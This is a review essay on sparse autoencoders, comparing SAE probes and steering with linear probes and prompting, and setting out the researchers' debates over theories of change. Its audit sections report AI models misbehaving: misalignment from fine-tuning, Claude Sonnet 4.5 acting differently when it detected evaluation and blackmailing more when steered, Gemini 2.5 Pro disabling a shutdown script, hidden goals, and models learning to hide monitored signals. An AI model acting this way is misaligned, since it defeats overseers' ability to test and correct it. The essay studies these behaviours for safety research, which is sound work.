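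Other studies show how much the outcome depends on the task. In *Do Sparse Autoencoders Generalize?*, Heindrich, Torr and colleagues (2025) tested whether probes could tell if a model had enough information to answer a question. On familiar data, linear probes reached about 90% accuracy and the best single latents about 80%. On other datasets, both performed inconsistently. For example, the linear probe did badly on questions about celebrities, while a few latents did well. Good latents often existed for the new datasets, but the usual method of choosing latents by their performance on the training data did not find them.

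SAE probes clearly performed best in Goodfire's *Deploying Interpretability to Production with Rakuten*, a 2025 study of how to detect names, addresses and other personal information in messages to an AI agent. For privacy reasons, the researchers had to train the probes on artificial messages and then use them on real ones. The SAE probes worked much better on the real messages than probes on raw activations did, and Rakuten, a Japanese technology company, deployed them.

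As an interpretability company, Goodfire had a stake in this result, but it reported facts that limit it. On English-only data the SAE probes had no advantage, and a smaller model trained specially for the task did as well or better. The probes classified individual words and word pieces, not whole prompts, and were not limited to a few latents. So the study does not contradict the harmful-intent result, but it does rule out the claim that SAE probes always generalize worse than probes on raw activations.

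### Would a perfect SAE have won?

All of these comparisons used the SAEs available to researchers. Marks's objection that even a perfect SAE might have lost depends on the premise that a sparse probe on perfect latents would beat a dense probe only if classifiers generalize better when they rely on a few sensible concepts. This hypothesis about classifiers could be false however good the SAE is.

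Marks thought the hypothesis might have been true, though he found the arguments for it somewhat weak. He was glad the team had tested it, but had seen little reason to expect interpretability to help in this setting.

The objection deserves to be taken seriously. The commenter on the takeaways post noted that a complex property may be made up of many basic concepts, so a probe with room for only a few will miss some of them even if each has its own perfect latent. A commenter on the Google DeepMind post suggested that the model's concept of harmful intent may be close to the labellers' but not identical. A perfect SAE would then find the model's version and score worse because that version differs from the labels. Smith and colleagues partly conceded the point, writing that in hindsight they were much more confused about whether even an optimal SAE should beat a linear probe on OOD prompts.

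Nanda defended the test in his exchange with Marks. People had hoped that SAEs would find concepts nobody was looking for, represent them crisply, and break activations down completely. He said the team had tested the last two hopes, and that an SAE that fulfilled them should have done better. The size of the gap also suggested to him that the SAEs had not found the right concepts, either because harmful intent is not one of the model's concepts or because the SAEs were bad.

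Nanda's "either" covers very different situations. If harmful intent is not one of the model's concepts, the SAE may have worked perfectly, which is Marks's point.

Marks's objection doesn't apply to the probe on activations reconstructed by the SAEs, because that probe was dense. With perfect SAEs, it would have lost nothing. It scored 0.048 or 0.039 lower on OOD prompts with these SAEs, which is a defect in the SAEs whatever one thinks about sparse classifiers. Marks agreed that poor reconstruction should count against SAEs in particular. But a loss of this size doesn't show that fixing the SAEs would have let a sparse probe win.

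Nobody can test a perfect SAE on Gemma, but researchers can build artificial data in which they know the true concepts. *Stop Probing, Start Coding* (Barin-Pacela, Joshi and colleagues, 2026) used data that packed many concepts into fewer dimensions, as the superposition hypothesis says a language model does. The researchers kept certain combinations of concepts out of the training data, then tested each method on those combinations. A method that was given the true pattern for every concept, and worked out separately for each input which concepts were active, reached about 97% accuracy. A similar method that had to learn the patterns itself reached 92% on the smaller problems, compared with 83% for a linear probe. SAEs had no consistent advantage over the raw activations, mainly because the patterns they learned pointed in the wrong directions.

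So a perfect decomposition can beat a linear probe by a wide margin, which favors Nanda. But the researchers defined the property to be detected as a single concept being strongly active, so they assumed what Marks doubted, that the property depends on few concepts. Settling the dispute mainly requires knowing whether harmful intent depends on few concepts, which remains open.

Marks described a test he would consider fair to SAEs, in which researchers would look at the latents and use their own understanding to decide which ones a classifier may use. This test relies on people being able to interpret the latents, whereas the harmful-intent test only limited how many a probe could use. The pruning experiment by Kantamneni and colleagues comes close, except that a language model chose the latents. Its modest gains are not very encouraging, but it covered only three datasets and started from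 latents that were already too narrow.

### How much the test counted

The team changed course partly because of this test, but it also cited negative results from three groups: Kantamneni and colleagues on probing, Farrell and colleagues on making a model forget dangerous knowledge, and Wu and colleagues on steering. These covered different uses, so they could not all have failed for the reason Marks gave. The papers on probing and forgetting each had a co-author from the Google DeepMind team, so the evidence was less independent than a list of three groups suggests.

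In his exchange with Marks, Nanda also cited defects found in SAEs, such as that they miss some concepts and that their latents often fail to activate when they should. He thought the few successes were either rather contrived or confined to discovery, where researchers don't know in advance what they are looking for.

Smith and colleagues were cautious about all evidence of this kind, because a success or failure might reflect only how well the task happened to suit SAEs. They therefore gave little weight to any one result and more to the overall pattern. They reasoned that if SAEs were a big step forward, it should not have been so hard to find convincing cases where they beat simpler methods. The harmful-intent test was part of that pattern, and the team disagreed about how much it should count. Nanda admitted that it had been the more emotionally salient result.

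## Whether a poor result in detection carries over to discovery

People had already named and labelled the concepts used in the harmful-intent test, in the 113 datasets of Kantamneni and colleagues, and in the work on steering and forgetting that helped persuade the Google DeepMind team. But researchers can also use an SAE to find concepts that had not occurred to them, and a method that is poor at detecting known concepts need not be poor at finding new ones.

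In the first kind of use, researchers act on a concept they have named in advance. They detect it in text, steer a model toward or away from it, or try to make the model forget it. In the second kind, they try to discover an unknown concept that answers a question, such as what changed inside a model during training.

A linear probe has a built-in advantage with known concepts. An SAE latent is active when $w_i \cdot x + b_i$ is above zero, so a detector that flags prompts where one latent exceeds a threshold is itself a linear probe, with weights learned without the labels. Someone who trains a probe can instead search all possible weights for the ones that best separate the labelled examples. With plenty of clean examples that resemble the test data, this search should find a probe at least as accurate as the latent. The SAE's best chances are in harder conditions, like those Kantamneni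 and colleagues tried, or when a classifier combines several latents in a way that no linear probe can match.

Nobody can label examples of a concept they haven't thought of, so this advantage disappears in discovery. At most, researchers have labels for an outcome, such as how many clicks each of a newspaper's headlines got. A probe trained on those numbers might predict clicks well, but it is only a long list of weights, so an editor couldn't learn from it what readers like.

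### Concepts as inputs and as outputs

Peng, Movva and colleagues (2026), in *Position: Use Sparse Autoencoders to Discover Unknowns*, argued that the distinction between detection and discovery explains why SAEs have such a mixed record. SAEs did badly on tasks where the concept was an input, such as detecting whether a text mentions dogs, making a model less sycophantic, or removing its knowledge of biosecurity, and did well on tasks where the concept was the output. "Unknown" here is relative to the question. A researcher who is familiar with surprise, as everyone is, may not know that it makes people click on a headline.

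Their first main example is a study of such questions led by co-author Rajiv Movva. The researchers trained an SAE on numerical representations of texts, picked out the latents that best predicted an outcome such as clicks, and had a language model label them. Each label became a hypothesis about what drives the outcome. They compared these hypotheses with ones they got by leaving out the SAE, by asking a language model directly, and by using older methods that look for recurring topics or phrases. The SAE led to more hypotheses that were statistically significant, and human raters found its hypotheses more helpful.

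The second example is work by Lindsey and others on how a language model produces its answers. A model wrote a couplet with lines ending in "grab it" and "rabbit". Latents for "rabbit" and for words that rhyme with "it" were active before the model began the second line, which suggests that it had planned the rhyme. The researchers confirmed this by intervening on the model. When the model added 36 and 59, one active latent stood for a final digit of 5 and another for sums of roughly 40 plus 50. Probably no one would build a labelled dataset for that second concept without a hint that it existed. The researchers used cross-layer transcoders, which are close relatives of SAEs. Google DeepMind's team noted this but still counted the planning result as a success for SAEs.

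Peng and colleagues also list smaller finds. Researchers compared the latents active on two models' outputs and noticed that the 13-billion-parameter version of OLMo 2 was better than the 7-billion one at using archaic spellings in historical texts, such as "wood" for "would". Others searched the human ratings that developers use to train chatbots and found that raters often favored toxic responses and disfavored ones that stressed environmental sustainability.

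The best argument for expecting SAEs to do better at discovery is that errors do less harm there. A latent that often fails to activate when it should, one of the defects that troubled the Google DeepMind team, makes a bad detector because every failure is a missed case. In discovery, the latent only has to suggest an idea. Researchers can then label the data for that concept directly and check whether the idea holds up, without using the latent again. This protects them from false leads, but if the SAE has no latent for the concept that matters, the idea never comes up.

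Google DeepMind's team made nearly the same distinction in its December 2025 post. In a talk that month, *Our Pivot To Pragmatic Interpretability*, Nanda (2025) called SAEs "actually pretty great" for coming up with hypotheses, but said they did worse than steering vectors and linear probes when the concept was already known.

Peng and colleagues used the distinction to call for more work with SAEs, including in the social and health sciences, while Nanda's team had used much the same evidence to justify doing less. The two groups could reach these different conclusions without disagreeing about SAEs. Peng and colleagues acknowledge that someone who thinks the most important problems involve known concepts could accept their whole analysis and still see no reason to put more effort into SAEs.

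### Steering is its own kind of test

The distinction isn't very tidy, because SAEs don't do uniformly badly on known concepts. The steering results show how much their performance depends on the details.

The main negative result comes from Wu, Arora and colleagues (2025), in *AxBench*, who compared about a dozen methods on two Gemma 2 models. They took 500 concepts for each layer they tested and had a language model write examples with and without each concept. Methods that needed training data got 144 examples per concept. For steering, a language model rated each response from 0 to 2 on whether it included the concept ($C$), followed the user's instruction ($I$) and was fluent ($F$). The overall score was the harmonic mean:

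$$\text{score} = \frac{3}{\frac{1}{C} + \frac{1}{I} + \frac{1}{F}}.$$

Ratings of 2, 2 and 1 give a score of 1.5, but a single rating of zero makes the score zero. For example, a fluent response about the Golden Gate Bridge that doesn't answer the question scores zero.

| Method | Detection (AUROC) | Steering (0 to 2) |
|---|---|---|
| Prompting: asking a model in words | 0.929 | 0.894 |
| Difference in means: average activations with the concept minus the average without it | 0.942 | 0.239 |
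| Linear probe | 0.940 | 0.098 |
| SAE latent chosen by its published label | 0.695 | 0.165 |
| SAE latent chosen using the labelled examples | 0.917 | 0.157 |

The linear probe was among the best methods at detection but was worse than the SAE at steering. Choosing the latent that best detected a concept also did not improve steering. So a detection result does not carry over even to another task with the same known concepts.

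The concepts came from the published labels of the SAEs' own latents, so each concept should have had a matching latent. Yet AUROC rose from 0.695 to 0.917 when the researchers ignored the labels and used data to choose the latent. A good detector often existed, but the label pointed to the wrong latent. Wu and colleagues said that the SAEs' poor results were at least partly due to the automatic labels, which tend to describe particular words and miss more abstract ideas. This is a reason for caution about discovery too, because a researcher who explores a model with an SAE relies on the same kind of labels. Even the higher score was only slightly above the 0.914 achieved by a classifier that just counted words.

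*SAEs Are Good for Steering* (Arad, Mueller and Belinkov, 2025) explained some of the steering failures by distinguishing latents that respond to the input from latents that affect the output. One latent in Gemma responded strongly to the word "primary". Turning it up a little did nothing, and turning it up a lot made the model write "school" over and over. Turning up a latent for hair by the right amount produced a normal sentence about a girl whose hair was a mess. Few latents were good at both responding to the input and affecting the output. The researchers therefore turned up each latent on a neutral prompt, measured whether the words associated with it became more likely, and discarded latents that had little effect.

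With the strictest filter, steering scores on the larger Gemma model reached 0.546 and 0.470 at two layers, compared with 0.191 and 0.140 in AxBench. The filter accounts for only part of the improvement, because the scores without it were already 0.293 and 0.387. It also presumably removed the concepts whose latents steered badly, so the filtered scores are averages over easier concepts. Prompting scored about 1.07 at both layers, roughly twice as high as the filtered latents.

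Jørgensen and Hansen (2026), in *Steering LLMs?*, tried to improve the labels instead. They took posts from Stack Exchange, a group of question-and-answer sites where users tag their posts by topic, and matched each latent to the tag that best fitted its activity. On several of the sites, SAEs with these labels steered about as well as LoRA, a form of fine-tuning that takes little compute, but not as well as prompting. The method needs labelled data, and it keeps only the 50 best matches between latents and tags, so it may not cover the concept someone wants to steer toward. Jørgensen and Hansen don't recommend it for products. They describe steering as controlled damage to a model and think it is mainly useful for confirming that a latent's label is correct.

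Choosing which latents to use for steering remains hard. *Enhancing SAE-based Steering via Neighbor Integrated Feature Selection* (2026) found that turning up more of the top-ranked latents together did not reliably improve steering, because some had little effect or steered the model in the wrong direction.

People may understand a latent but be unable to steer with it. In *Does Higher Interpretability Imply Better Utility?*, Wang, Hu and colleagues (2026) trained 90 SAEs of various designs on three models. They scored each SAE on how well its labels predicted which texts activate the latents, and on how well it steered. The rank correlation between the two scores (Kendall's $\tau_b$) was about 0.30. Ignoring ties, this means that of two SAEs picked at random, the more interpretable one also steers better about 65% of the time, compared with 50% by chance. The researchers then found a way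 of choosing latents that improved steering by about 53% over Arad and colleagues' method, and the correlation vanished when they used those latents.

This is mildly reassuring for someone hoping to use SAEs for discovery. Discovery depends on latents that people can understand. If their interpretability has so little to do with steering, then both poor steering scores and the recent improvements in steering are weak evidence about whether SAEs are useful for discovery.

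The clearest success with a known concept is still Goodfire's classifier for personal information, which Google DeepMind's team itself called an interesting counterpoint. Goodfire offered several guesses about why its result differed from earlier ones. The shift from artificial to real messages may have been larger than the shifts in previous tests. Its SAE was also smaller relative to the model, with 8 latents for every number in the activations where most earlier work had used 32, and much of the text was in Japanese, which the underlying model did not officially support. These guesses all concern the data or the SAE's design, not whether anyone had named the concept beforehand. Whether a concept is already known helps predict whether an SAE will underperform, but it doesn't settle the matter.

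### SAEs in audits of frontier models

An audit checks a model for unwanted behavior, often before release. It is a natural place for discovery because the worst problems may be ones nobody has thought to test for.

The most detailed case comes from OpenAI's *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* (Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues, 2025). Earlier researchers had found that fine-tuning GPT-4o on insecure code also made it malicious in conversations unrelated to code. This effect, called emergent misalignment, was puzzling because writing insecure code is so different from being generally evil.

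The OpenAI researchers trained an SAE with 2.1 million latents on GPT-4o. They ran 44 test prompts through the model before and after harmful fine-tuning, and ranked the latents by how much more active they had become. They then steered the model with each of the top 1,000 and kept the 10 that controlled the bad behavior most strongly. The strongest was most active on quotes from morally questionable characters, and they named it the "toxic persona" latent. Turning it up made the original GPT-4o misbehave, and turning it down suppressed the misbehavior in the fine-tuned models. Several of the other nine related to sarcasm. These results suggested that the model had learned to imitate many kinds of character from its original training text, and that the harmful fine-tuning had strengthened the nasty ones.

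The same latent also became noticeably more active when only 5% of the fine-tuning data was bad, while the ordinary test for misalignment still showed 0%. That test first detected a problem at 25% bad data for health advice and 75% for code.

The researchers said the work had made them more optimistic about SAEs, and that they had progressed faster with them than with simpler methods for working with a model's representations. The claim about speed is hard for anyone else to check. They also acknowledged that the audit was easy, because they already knew about the misbehavior, could trigger it at will, and were comparing a model with a lightly altered copy of itself. In a harder version, they set aside the 44 test prompts and ranked the latents using only the fine-tuning data. The toxic persona latent and three sarcasm latents still ranked in the top 100. A person could read a list that short,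 but would still need to know what kind of harm to look for in order to pick out the latents that cause it.

In *Data Attribution of Emergent Misalignment with Persona Features*, Vetter, Kaczér and colleagues (2026) found similar latents in four open-weight models. Steering a well-behaved model with just one of these latents caused up to 62% of its responses to be misaligned, and steering could also return misaligned models to nearly normal. They then searched a million web documents for text linked to the latents and found many stories about villains and domination. However, text with these themes was not enough to cause emergent misalignment. The structure of the responses, or phrasing typical of AI-written text, also played an important role. The latents had revealed only part of the cause, and the researchers needed further experiments to show this.

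Anthropic now uses SAEs as one of several tools for examining new models. In the system card for Claude Opus 4.6, it said it had experimented with SAE latents and other interpretability methods as practical tools for investigating the model's behavior. *White-Box Interpretability*, an outside summary of the methods Anthropic used on Claude Mythos Preview, describes an SAE trained about two-thirds of the way through the model. Its latents had labels such as "strategic manipulation", "avoiding suspicion" and "guilt and shame over moral wrongdoing", and Anthropic looked for the ones that mattered most to the model's behavior.

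An auditor who notices for the first time that a "strategic manipulation" latent is active has discovered something. If the auditor then watches that latent on every later model, the task has become detection, because the concept is now known. The auditor could then collect labelled examples and train a probe, which may well work better than the latent.

An earlier Anthropic audit shows that the second stage can require only simple tools. When Anthropic tested Claude Sonnet 4.5, the model seemed to misbehave 0% of the time, largely because it recognized that it was being tested. The *Claude Sonnet 4.5 System Card* describes experiments that suppressed the model's internal representations of being under evaluation. With that awareness partly suppressed, the rate rose to about 8%. According to Google DeepMind's team, the best method was a steering vector made from a single pair of contrasting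 prompts, and SAEs did not beat it. The team admitted that in 2024 it would certainly have predicted that SAEs would make this kind of steering easier.

### Discovery needs baselines too

The tests in which SAEs did poorly compared them with strong alternatives on hundreds of concepts. Most of the evidence for SAEs in discovery is individual finds. These are valuable, but each shows only that an SAE can lead to an idea, and a simpler method might have led to the same idea sooner. People also seldom write up the times they read latents and learned nothing.

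Simpler methods sometimes work just as well when researchers try them. Kantamneni and colleagues could find accidental patterns in datasets without an SAE. In a well-known exercise, researchers led by Sam Marks trained a secret goal into a model, and other researchers, who did not know the goal, tried to uncover it. SAEs helped, and Google DeepMind's team counts this among SAEs' successes in discovery. But the investigators also had a dataset that contained some obviously suspicious training documents, so in the team's view some of the solutions amounted to a "fancy semantic search", and it was unclear whether they would work on a real hidden goal.

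The team's own investigations often needed no access to a model's internals. The team found that Gemini 2.5 Pro would sometimes disable a script that was going to shut it down before it had finished a set of math problems. This looked like self-preservation, but the model's written reasoning suggested that it was only confused by two conflicting instructions. When the researchers then told it that shutting down took absolute priority, it always complied. The team also reports that the best way to get a model to reveal secret knowledge was to write the start of its answer for it, such as "My secret plan is", and let it continue.

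Simple alternatives like these have become stronger as models have improved. Google DeepMind, for example, has built an AI agent that questions two models and compares their replies. Without an SAE, such an agent can look for the kind of difference that researchers found between the two OLMo models. It would have more trouble finding a model's plan for a rhyme or the steps it uses to add numbers, because these may not appear in the model's replies. The case for SAEs in discovery is probably strongest for questions like these, and weaker where a person or a model could find the answer by reading the text.

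## How a team's goals and theory of change enter its verdict

Peng et al. and Google DeepMind's team prioritized SAEs differently because their goals differed. In its December 2025 post, Google DeepMind's team explained how it chooses tests based on its goals and uses those tests to judge each method.

### From the final goal to a ranking of methods

The team's final goal, that AGI should go well, is too broad for choosing the next experiment, so the team narrows it. In its main worked example, the theory of change is that people will be safer if they can find out how well aligned a future model is, meaning how closely its aims match what its developers intended. Tests can't show this if the model behaves well only because it has noticed the test. The team therefore sets an intermediate goal, which it calls a North Star, of stopping models from acting differently during tests. This leads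 to the proxy task already described, suppressing that behavior in a current model.

Methods are compared only at this last step. On Claude Sonnet 4.5, SAEs did no better than a simple steering vector. This result shows how well the methods worked on one task with one model. Anyone who uses it to advise safety researchers on which methods to use has to accept every step that led to the task.

Any of those steps could be wrong. If developers could write tests so realistic that no model noticed them, nobody would need to suppress a model's awareness of being tested. The team doubts that this will work for long, partly because models can recognize text written by a language model, which rules out most of the easy ways to make tests. The proxy task might also measure the wrong thing. The steering vector that suppressed Sonnet's awareness of being tested might also have contained concepts related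 to misbehavior, and so have caused the misbehavior it seemed to reveal. The team doesn't think this happened, but considers it important to check.

The team chooses a proxy task by asking whether success on it would make them believe they were closer to the intermediate goal. A lie detector that reacts only when a model writes "I should lie now" could get a perfect score on a badly chosen test and still miss real deception.

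A commenter under the post raised a similar worry about the team's finding that the best way to extract a secret from a model is to write the start of its answer for it. This may work best only because today's models are not aware of the trick. The commenter suggested making some models aware of it and comparing the methods again. If the trick stopped working, methods that read a model's internals might rank higher, even though the team's goals had not changed.

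Researchers don't always take the steps in order, and a theory of change can explain why a result matters even if it didn't lead anyone to that result. By the team's own account, the Sonnet work began when researchers at Anthropic wondered what would happen if they steered the model toward thinking it was in real use. The steered model blackmailed more. Jack Lindsey, who leads that group, finds objective tasks useful as a final check but not particularly helpful during the research. On another of his projects, researchers spent a month or two on the vague question of what a chatbot's "assistant" persona is before they had anything to measure. Google DeepMind's team thinks that project might have gone nowhere if the researchers had looked for proxy tasks from the start.

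### The premises behind the approach

The team named two "load-bearing" beliefs: its main priority is to ensure that AGI goes well, and it wants its work to pay off within about ten years. It therefore limited its advice to researchers "who share our goals", writing that more of them should take a pragmatic approach. But it also claimed that much of the approach would still apply if either premise changed.

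The team concedes that theories of change would matter less if the goal were to understand neural networks for its own sake. Even then, it would want researchers to check their insights against objective tasks, such as predicting what an intervention will do.

One of its examples shows how this change of goal might affect the verdict on SAEs. Researchers supervised by the team found latents that seemed to be active on the names of people and things only if the model could recall facts about them. By steering with these latents, they could make the model invent an answer when it would otherwise have said it didn't know, or say it didn't know something it could have answered. The team valued this more as evidence that SAEs are good for exploration than for what it revealed about invented answers. Someone who simply wanted to understand how language models work would value the finding itself,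 and would probably rate SAEs more highly as a result. The advice to use objective tasks still applies under that goal, but SAEs might deserve a higher priority.

*In Defense of Curiosity* (Bau, 2025), a reply to the pragmatic post, divides the research in David Bau's interpretability lab into detecting deception in AI, helping people learn from AI, and finding out what thinking is. Bau considers detecting deception the most pragmatic of these goals, but he considers it less important than helping people learn, for example by teaching them things that only AI systems have discovered so far. He doesn't discuss SAEs, but a tool that finds concepts nobody has named could plausibly be more useful for helping people learn than for detecting harmful requests.

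If AGI were 20 years away, the team would still want frequent feedback, because it believes that long-term progress breaks down into short steps and that researchers take those steps faster with feedback. Again, the verdict on SAEs would be more likely to change than this way of working. Smith and colleagues could not tell which flaws in SAEs were fundamental. A team with 20 years could spend three of them finding out, but Google DeepMind's team can hardly spare that long, because it especially values work that would be useful if AGI arrives in two to five years.

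The approach also depends on a premise missing from the team's list: today's models are a fair guide to the dangerous ones. Without it, we would learn little from any proxy task. The team defends this premise in an appendix, where it predicts that if AGI comes soon, the first truly dangerous systems will be fairly similar to current ones. It accepts that people who expect something very different may prefer more basic research on topics such as superposition, which have stayed relevant for years and across different kinds of network. But those people should also expect less from nearly all safety experiments on current models. For them, SAEs' successes and their underperformance on Gemma and Sonnet are both weak evidence.

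On one point, the team holds others to its own standard. It wrote that people should judge ambitious reverse-engineering as they would any pragmatic method, by how much it helps with tasks rather than by how closely it approximates a network. It expected this to be controversial.

### The same results and different hopes

People with different theories of change had valued SAEs, and the disappointing results weakened some of their hopes more than others. In the comments under the March 2025 announcement, Marks wrote that he had not fully realized how many people valued SAEs as a step toward "enumerative safety". *Against Almost Every Theory of Impact of Interpretability* attributes to Nanda this idea that researchers could list all of a model's features (the concepts it represents) and look through them for dangerous ones.

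Such a list would have to be complete, since a missing feature might be the dangerous one, and the known gaps in SAEs make them a poor basis for it. *Against Almost Every Theory of Impact of Interpretability* also argues that even a perfect list might not be enough. A feature that responds to guns may mean only that the model can recognize a gun. A model is dangerous because of high-level abilities such as hacking, which may come from a combination of features that are each harmless.

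Nanda had already lowered his hopes by July 2025, when Wiblin interviewed him. According to Wiblin's summary of the interview, picking up 90% of a model's concepts 90% of the time should help, as long as other techniques fill the gaps.

Marks had never needed completeness. He thinks that if interpretability is ever to be useful, vague, approximate interpretability should be useful already. He had been treating SAEs as a sophisticated way of sorting activations into clusters, loosely connected to the model's mechanisms. He agreed that people who had hoped for exhaustive accuracy "probably do have a big update to make".

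A calculation with invented numbers shows how one result can affect two people so differently. After SAEs lose to a linear probe, a person's odds on a hope change as follows:

$$\text{new odds} = \text{old odds} \times \frac{P(\text{SAEs lose} \mid \text{hope is right})}{P(\text{SAEs lose} \mid \text{hope is wrong})}.$$

Clara and Ben can reasonably draw different conclusions if SAEs lose a probing comparison, because they hope for different things from SAEs. Clara hopes SAEs will provide a complete list of concepts. She thinks they have a 20% chance of losing if she is right and an 80% chance if she is wrong, so if she starts at 50% confidence, a loss lowers it to 20%. Ben hopes only that SAEs will give him useful ideas, which he thinks has little to do with probing. He puts the chance of a loss at 70% if he is right and 80% if he is wrong, so a loss lowers his confidence from 50% to about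 47%.

Marks puts only about 35% of interpretability's expected value on finding problems that nobody anticipated. He expects more from supervising a model's thinking when no available data can isolate the part that matters. For example, a model might give the answer it believes or the answer it thinks a person will believe, and the two could match on every question that people can check.

In an earlier experiment, Marks and others used SAE latents to stop a classifier from relying on gender, without any labelled data that isolated gender. Someone later found that deleting gendered words also worked well. This made Marks less confident that the method would work on harder cases, but he still thought interpretability could solve such problems when almost nothing else could. Another commenter doubted that this situation would arise often, because a team could put the same effort into creating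 the missing data. The probing results don't help settle how often it will arise, because that depends on what data future developers can get.

### The case for full understanding

Four days after the pragmatic post, Leo Gao, who works on interpretability at OpenAI, published a personal defense of the ambitious approach, *An Ambitious Vision for Interpretability* (Gao, 2025). Gao also wants to make AGI safe, but expects it to look very different from current models. An alignment method is more likely to keep working on such a system, or at least to give some warning before it fails, if people know why it works. Gao compares the alternative to fixing broken software by changing settings until the problem goes away, a fix that may last, though nobody knows for how long.

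Gao's other argument is about cases where a model's behavior fits several explanations, as it might if the model were scheming. A programmer who investigates a fault by printing a few values at a time may slowly build up a misleading picture. With a debugger, which shows the program's internal state as it runs, the same programmer may suddenly notice several wrong assumptions. Gao hopes that fully understanding a network would similarly help people who study AI notice their wrong assumptions.

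Gao agrees with the pragmatic team that researchers need regular evidence of progress, but wants to measure different things. One test checks whether people understand a model's features. Researchers write an explanation of when each feature is active, use the explanations to predict the activations, and put the predictions into the model in place of the real values. If the explanations are right, the model should work as well as before. Another test checks whether a circuit, a small set of connected parts that researchers believe produces a particular behavior, is both necessary and sufficient for that behavior. Every existing technique scores zero on the strictest measures Gao's side can devise, so researchers start with less strict measures and work up.

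Google DeepMind's team had earlier struggled to interpret a similar measure, the error in an SAE's copy of a model's activations. An SAE with no error would have been extremely useful, but the team could not say how useful it was to reduce the error without eliminating it. Gao's intermediate scores are open to the same objection.

The best evidence for Gao's optimism comes from OpenAI's work on circuits. In 2022, researchers explained one simple behavior of a language model with a circuit of more than two dozen attention heads, the parts of a model that move information between words. Each head has 64 channels, so the circuit had over 1,500. Gao's group can now explain behaviors of roughly similar complexity with about half a dozen channels and neurons, by training new models in which most of the weights, the numbers that connect one part to another, are zero. In *Weight-sparse transformers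 have interpretable circuits* (Gao and colleagues, 2025), the circuits in these models were roughly 16 times smaller than those in ordinary models that predict text about equally well. Removing only the circuit made the model much worse at the task, so the circuit was necessary.

These models are designed to be understood, so success with them does not show that anyone can understand an existing model. The researchers have tried to connect the two with "bridges" that convert an ordinary model's activations into a sparse one's and back. Gao also acknowledged that randomly picked parts of the sparse models were generally much harder to interpret than the parts in the chosen circuits. *Individual Parameters in Weight-Sparse Transformers Appear Interpretable* (2026) reports some progress on this, finding that a substantial fraction of the individual nonzero weights in such models can be explained,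 far more than in ordinary ones.

OpenAI's work on sparse circuits is still very far from frontier models, and OpenAI calls it "a very ambitious bet" in *understanding neural networks through sparse circuits*. Gao accepts that the technique can't itself scale to frontier models, but wants to use it to produce a fully interpretable equivalent of GPT-1, OpenAI's language model from 2018, and apply the lessons to GPT-2.

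| Step | Google DeepMind's team | Gao |
|---|---|---|
| Final goal | AGI goes well | Alignment that still works on AGI unlike today's models |
| Theory of change | Partial understanding helps to solve chosen safety problems | People who know why a method works can tell when it will fail |
| Intermediate goal | For example, models that act the same when tested | A fully understood small model, then larger ones |
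| Measure of progress | Success on a proxy task, compared with simple methods | How faithfully explanations account for what the network does |

A linear probe is a serious rival to an SAE by the team's measure but hardly one by Gao's, because a probe can detect harmful requests perfectly and still explain almost nothing about the model. However, the information SAEs discard also counts against them by Gao's measure, probably more heavily than by the team's, since a pragmatic team can tolerate errors that don't affect its task.

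### Whether the goal is attainable

A commenter under Gao's post objected that full understanding is probably impossible because no person could hold all the detail in a large AI system. Requiring only that a person could answer any specific question given enough time doesn't help much, because to be certain of one answer, the person would have to rule out hidden structure anywhere else in the network that might invalidate it. Gao could settle for answers that are well supported but not certain, but even these are hard to get in practice, partly because of self-repair. When researchers disable one part of a network, other parts may compensate, which hides what the disabled part was doing. The commenter asked why, if Gao settles for such answers, the approach should be called ambitious rather than pragmatic.

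The objection is stronger against the slogan than against the research. The same commenter liked most of the ambitious projects and wanted the field to continue them, partly because many seemed more likely to apply to very different future systems. Gao had conceded that full understanding might not be possible, but argued that research exists to take large risks for large potential benefits.

Another commenter argued that ambitious work doesn't have to reach perfection to be worthwhile. Many pragmatic methods find a signal of bad behavior and then push the model to reduce it. This can teach the model to hide the signal, which limits how useful such methods can be. Deeper understanding might let developers correct the cause of a problem, and might be harder for the model to evade. The commenter thought research should count as promising if it could produce useful results after ten years of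 effort, perhaps with a lot of help from AI. Google DeepMind's team also plans on about ten years, so the disagreement is about how much ambitious research could achieve in that time.

Paul Christiano shares the team's goal and its sense of urgency, but he still bets on full explanation. In *Returning to ARC* (Christiano, 2026), he explained why he went back to lead the Alignment Research Center (ARC), which tries to explain how neural networks produce their behavior. Anyone can test GPT-5.6 on a set of math problems, but nobody can yet predict its score by analyzing the network's arithmetic. Christiano hopes that explanations good enough for such predictions would also show when a model will stop being honest and help developers train it better. He considers ambitious mechanistic interpretability quite similar to ARC's approach, but less likely to succeed.

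He gives ARC about a 10% chance of achieving its most ambitious goals in time. He puts the chance that existing alignment methods will fail before AI becomes broadly superhuman at 20–30%, and he wants a backup plan for that case. He estimates that ARC's next few years of work might reduce the risk of an AI takeover from, say, 20% to 19.6%, which he considers an exceptional opportunity by the standards of the field.

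In the comments, Christiano wrote that one of the main arguments against a project like his is that existing methods could fairly likely work in principle, but AI takes over anyway because developers apply them badly. In that case, it would help to put more effort into practical methods rather than a backup plan, which would not address the problem. So two people can accept both of the team's listed premises and still choose different research, because one is preparing in case existing methods fail and the other is trying to make them work.

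### Should a theory of change guide research at all?

Richard Ngo, another AI safety researcher, objected to the team's whole way of choosing projects. In a comment under Google DeepMind's post, he argued that thinking about theories of change and benefits within ten years turns people away from important science, which often comes from open-ended curiosity. Newton and Darwin could hardly have predicted how mechanics and evolution would change the world, especially before they had developed the theories.

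This shows that some of the greatest discoveries had no theory of change behind them, but not that research without one is likely to produce great discoveries, because we rarely hear about the curious people who found nothing. Bau similarly cites Galileo as someone who pointed a telescope at the sky for no practical reason. When a reader objected that Galileo had been hoping to shed light on the deepest questions of the time, Bau agreed and revised the essay.

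The team leaves some room for this kind of research in what it calls exploratory projects, where researchers follow their curiosity for a fixed period, ideally two weeks, and then look for an objective test of what they have found. The team admits that the most important insights may come from undirected exploration, and its members disagree about how much of it there should be. But they expect researchers to do too much of it, because many researchers enjoy it most.

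Ngo also complained more broadly that much of the AI safety field had become "marginalist" and no longer even aimed to solve alignment. Rohin Shah, a safety researcher at Google DeepMind, replied that the vast majority of progress comes from marginalist work, and that many people believe such work can substantially reduce the risk from AI. Shah thought that several current lines of research, such as monitoring a model's written reasoning, could determine whether catastrophe is avoided, though perhaps nobody would know beforehand that they had succeeded.

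Ngo then dropped the word "marginalist" and instead divided the field into work that is useful mainly through politics, engineering to make models more aligned, and science that might explain something fundamental about intelligence. Ngo wanted more science, and worried that pragmatic interpretability would start as engineering and end up supplying evidence to persuade politicians and lab leaders. Shah noted that "engineering" in this sense includes much of what most people would call science.

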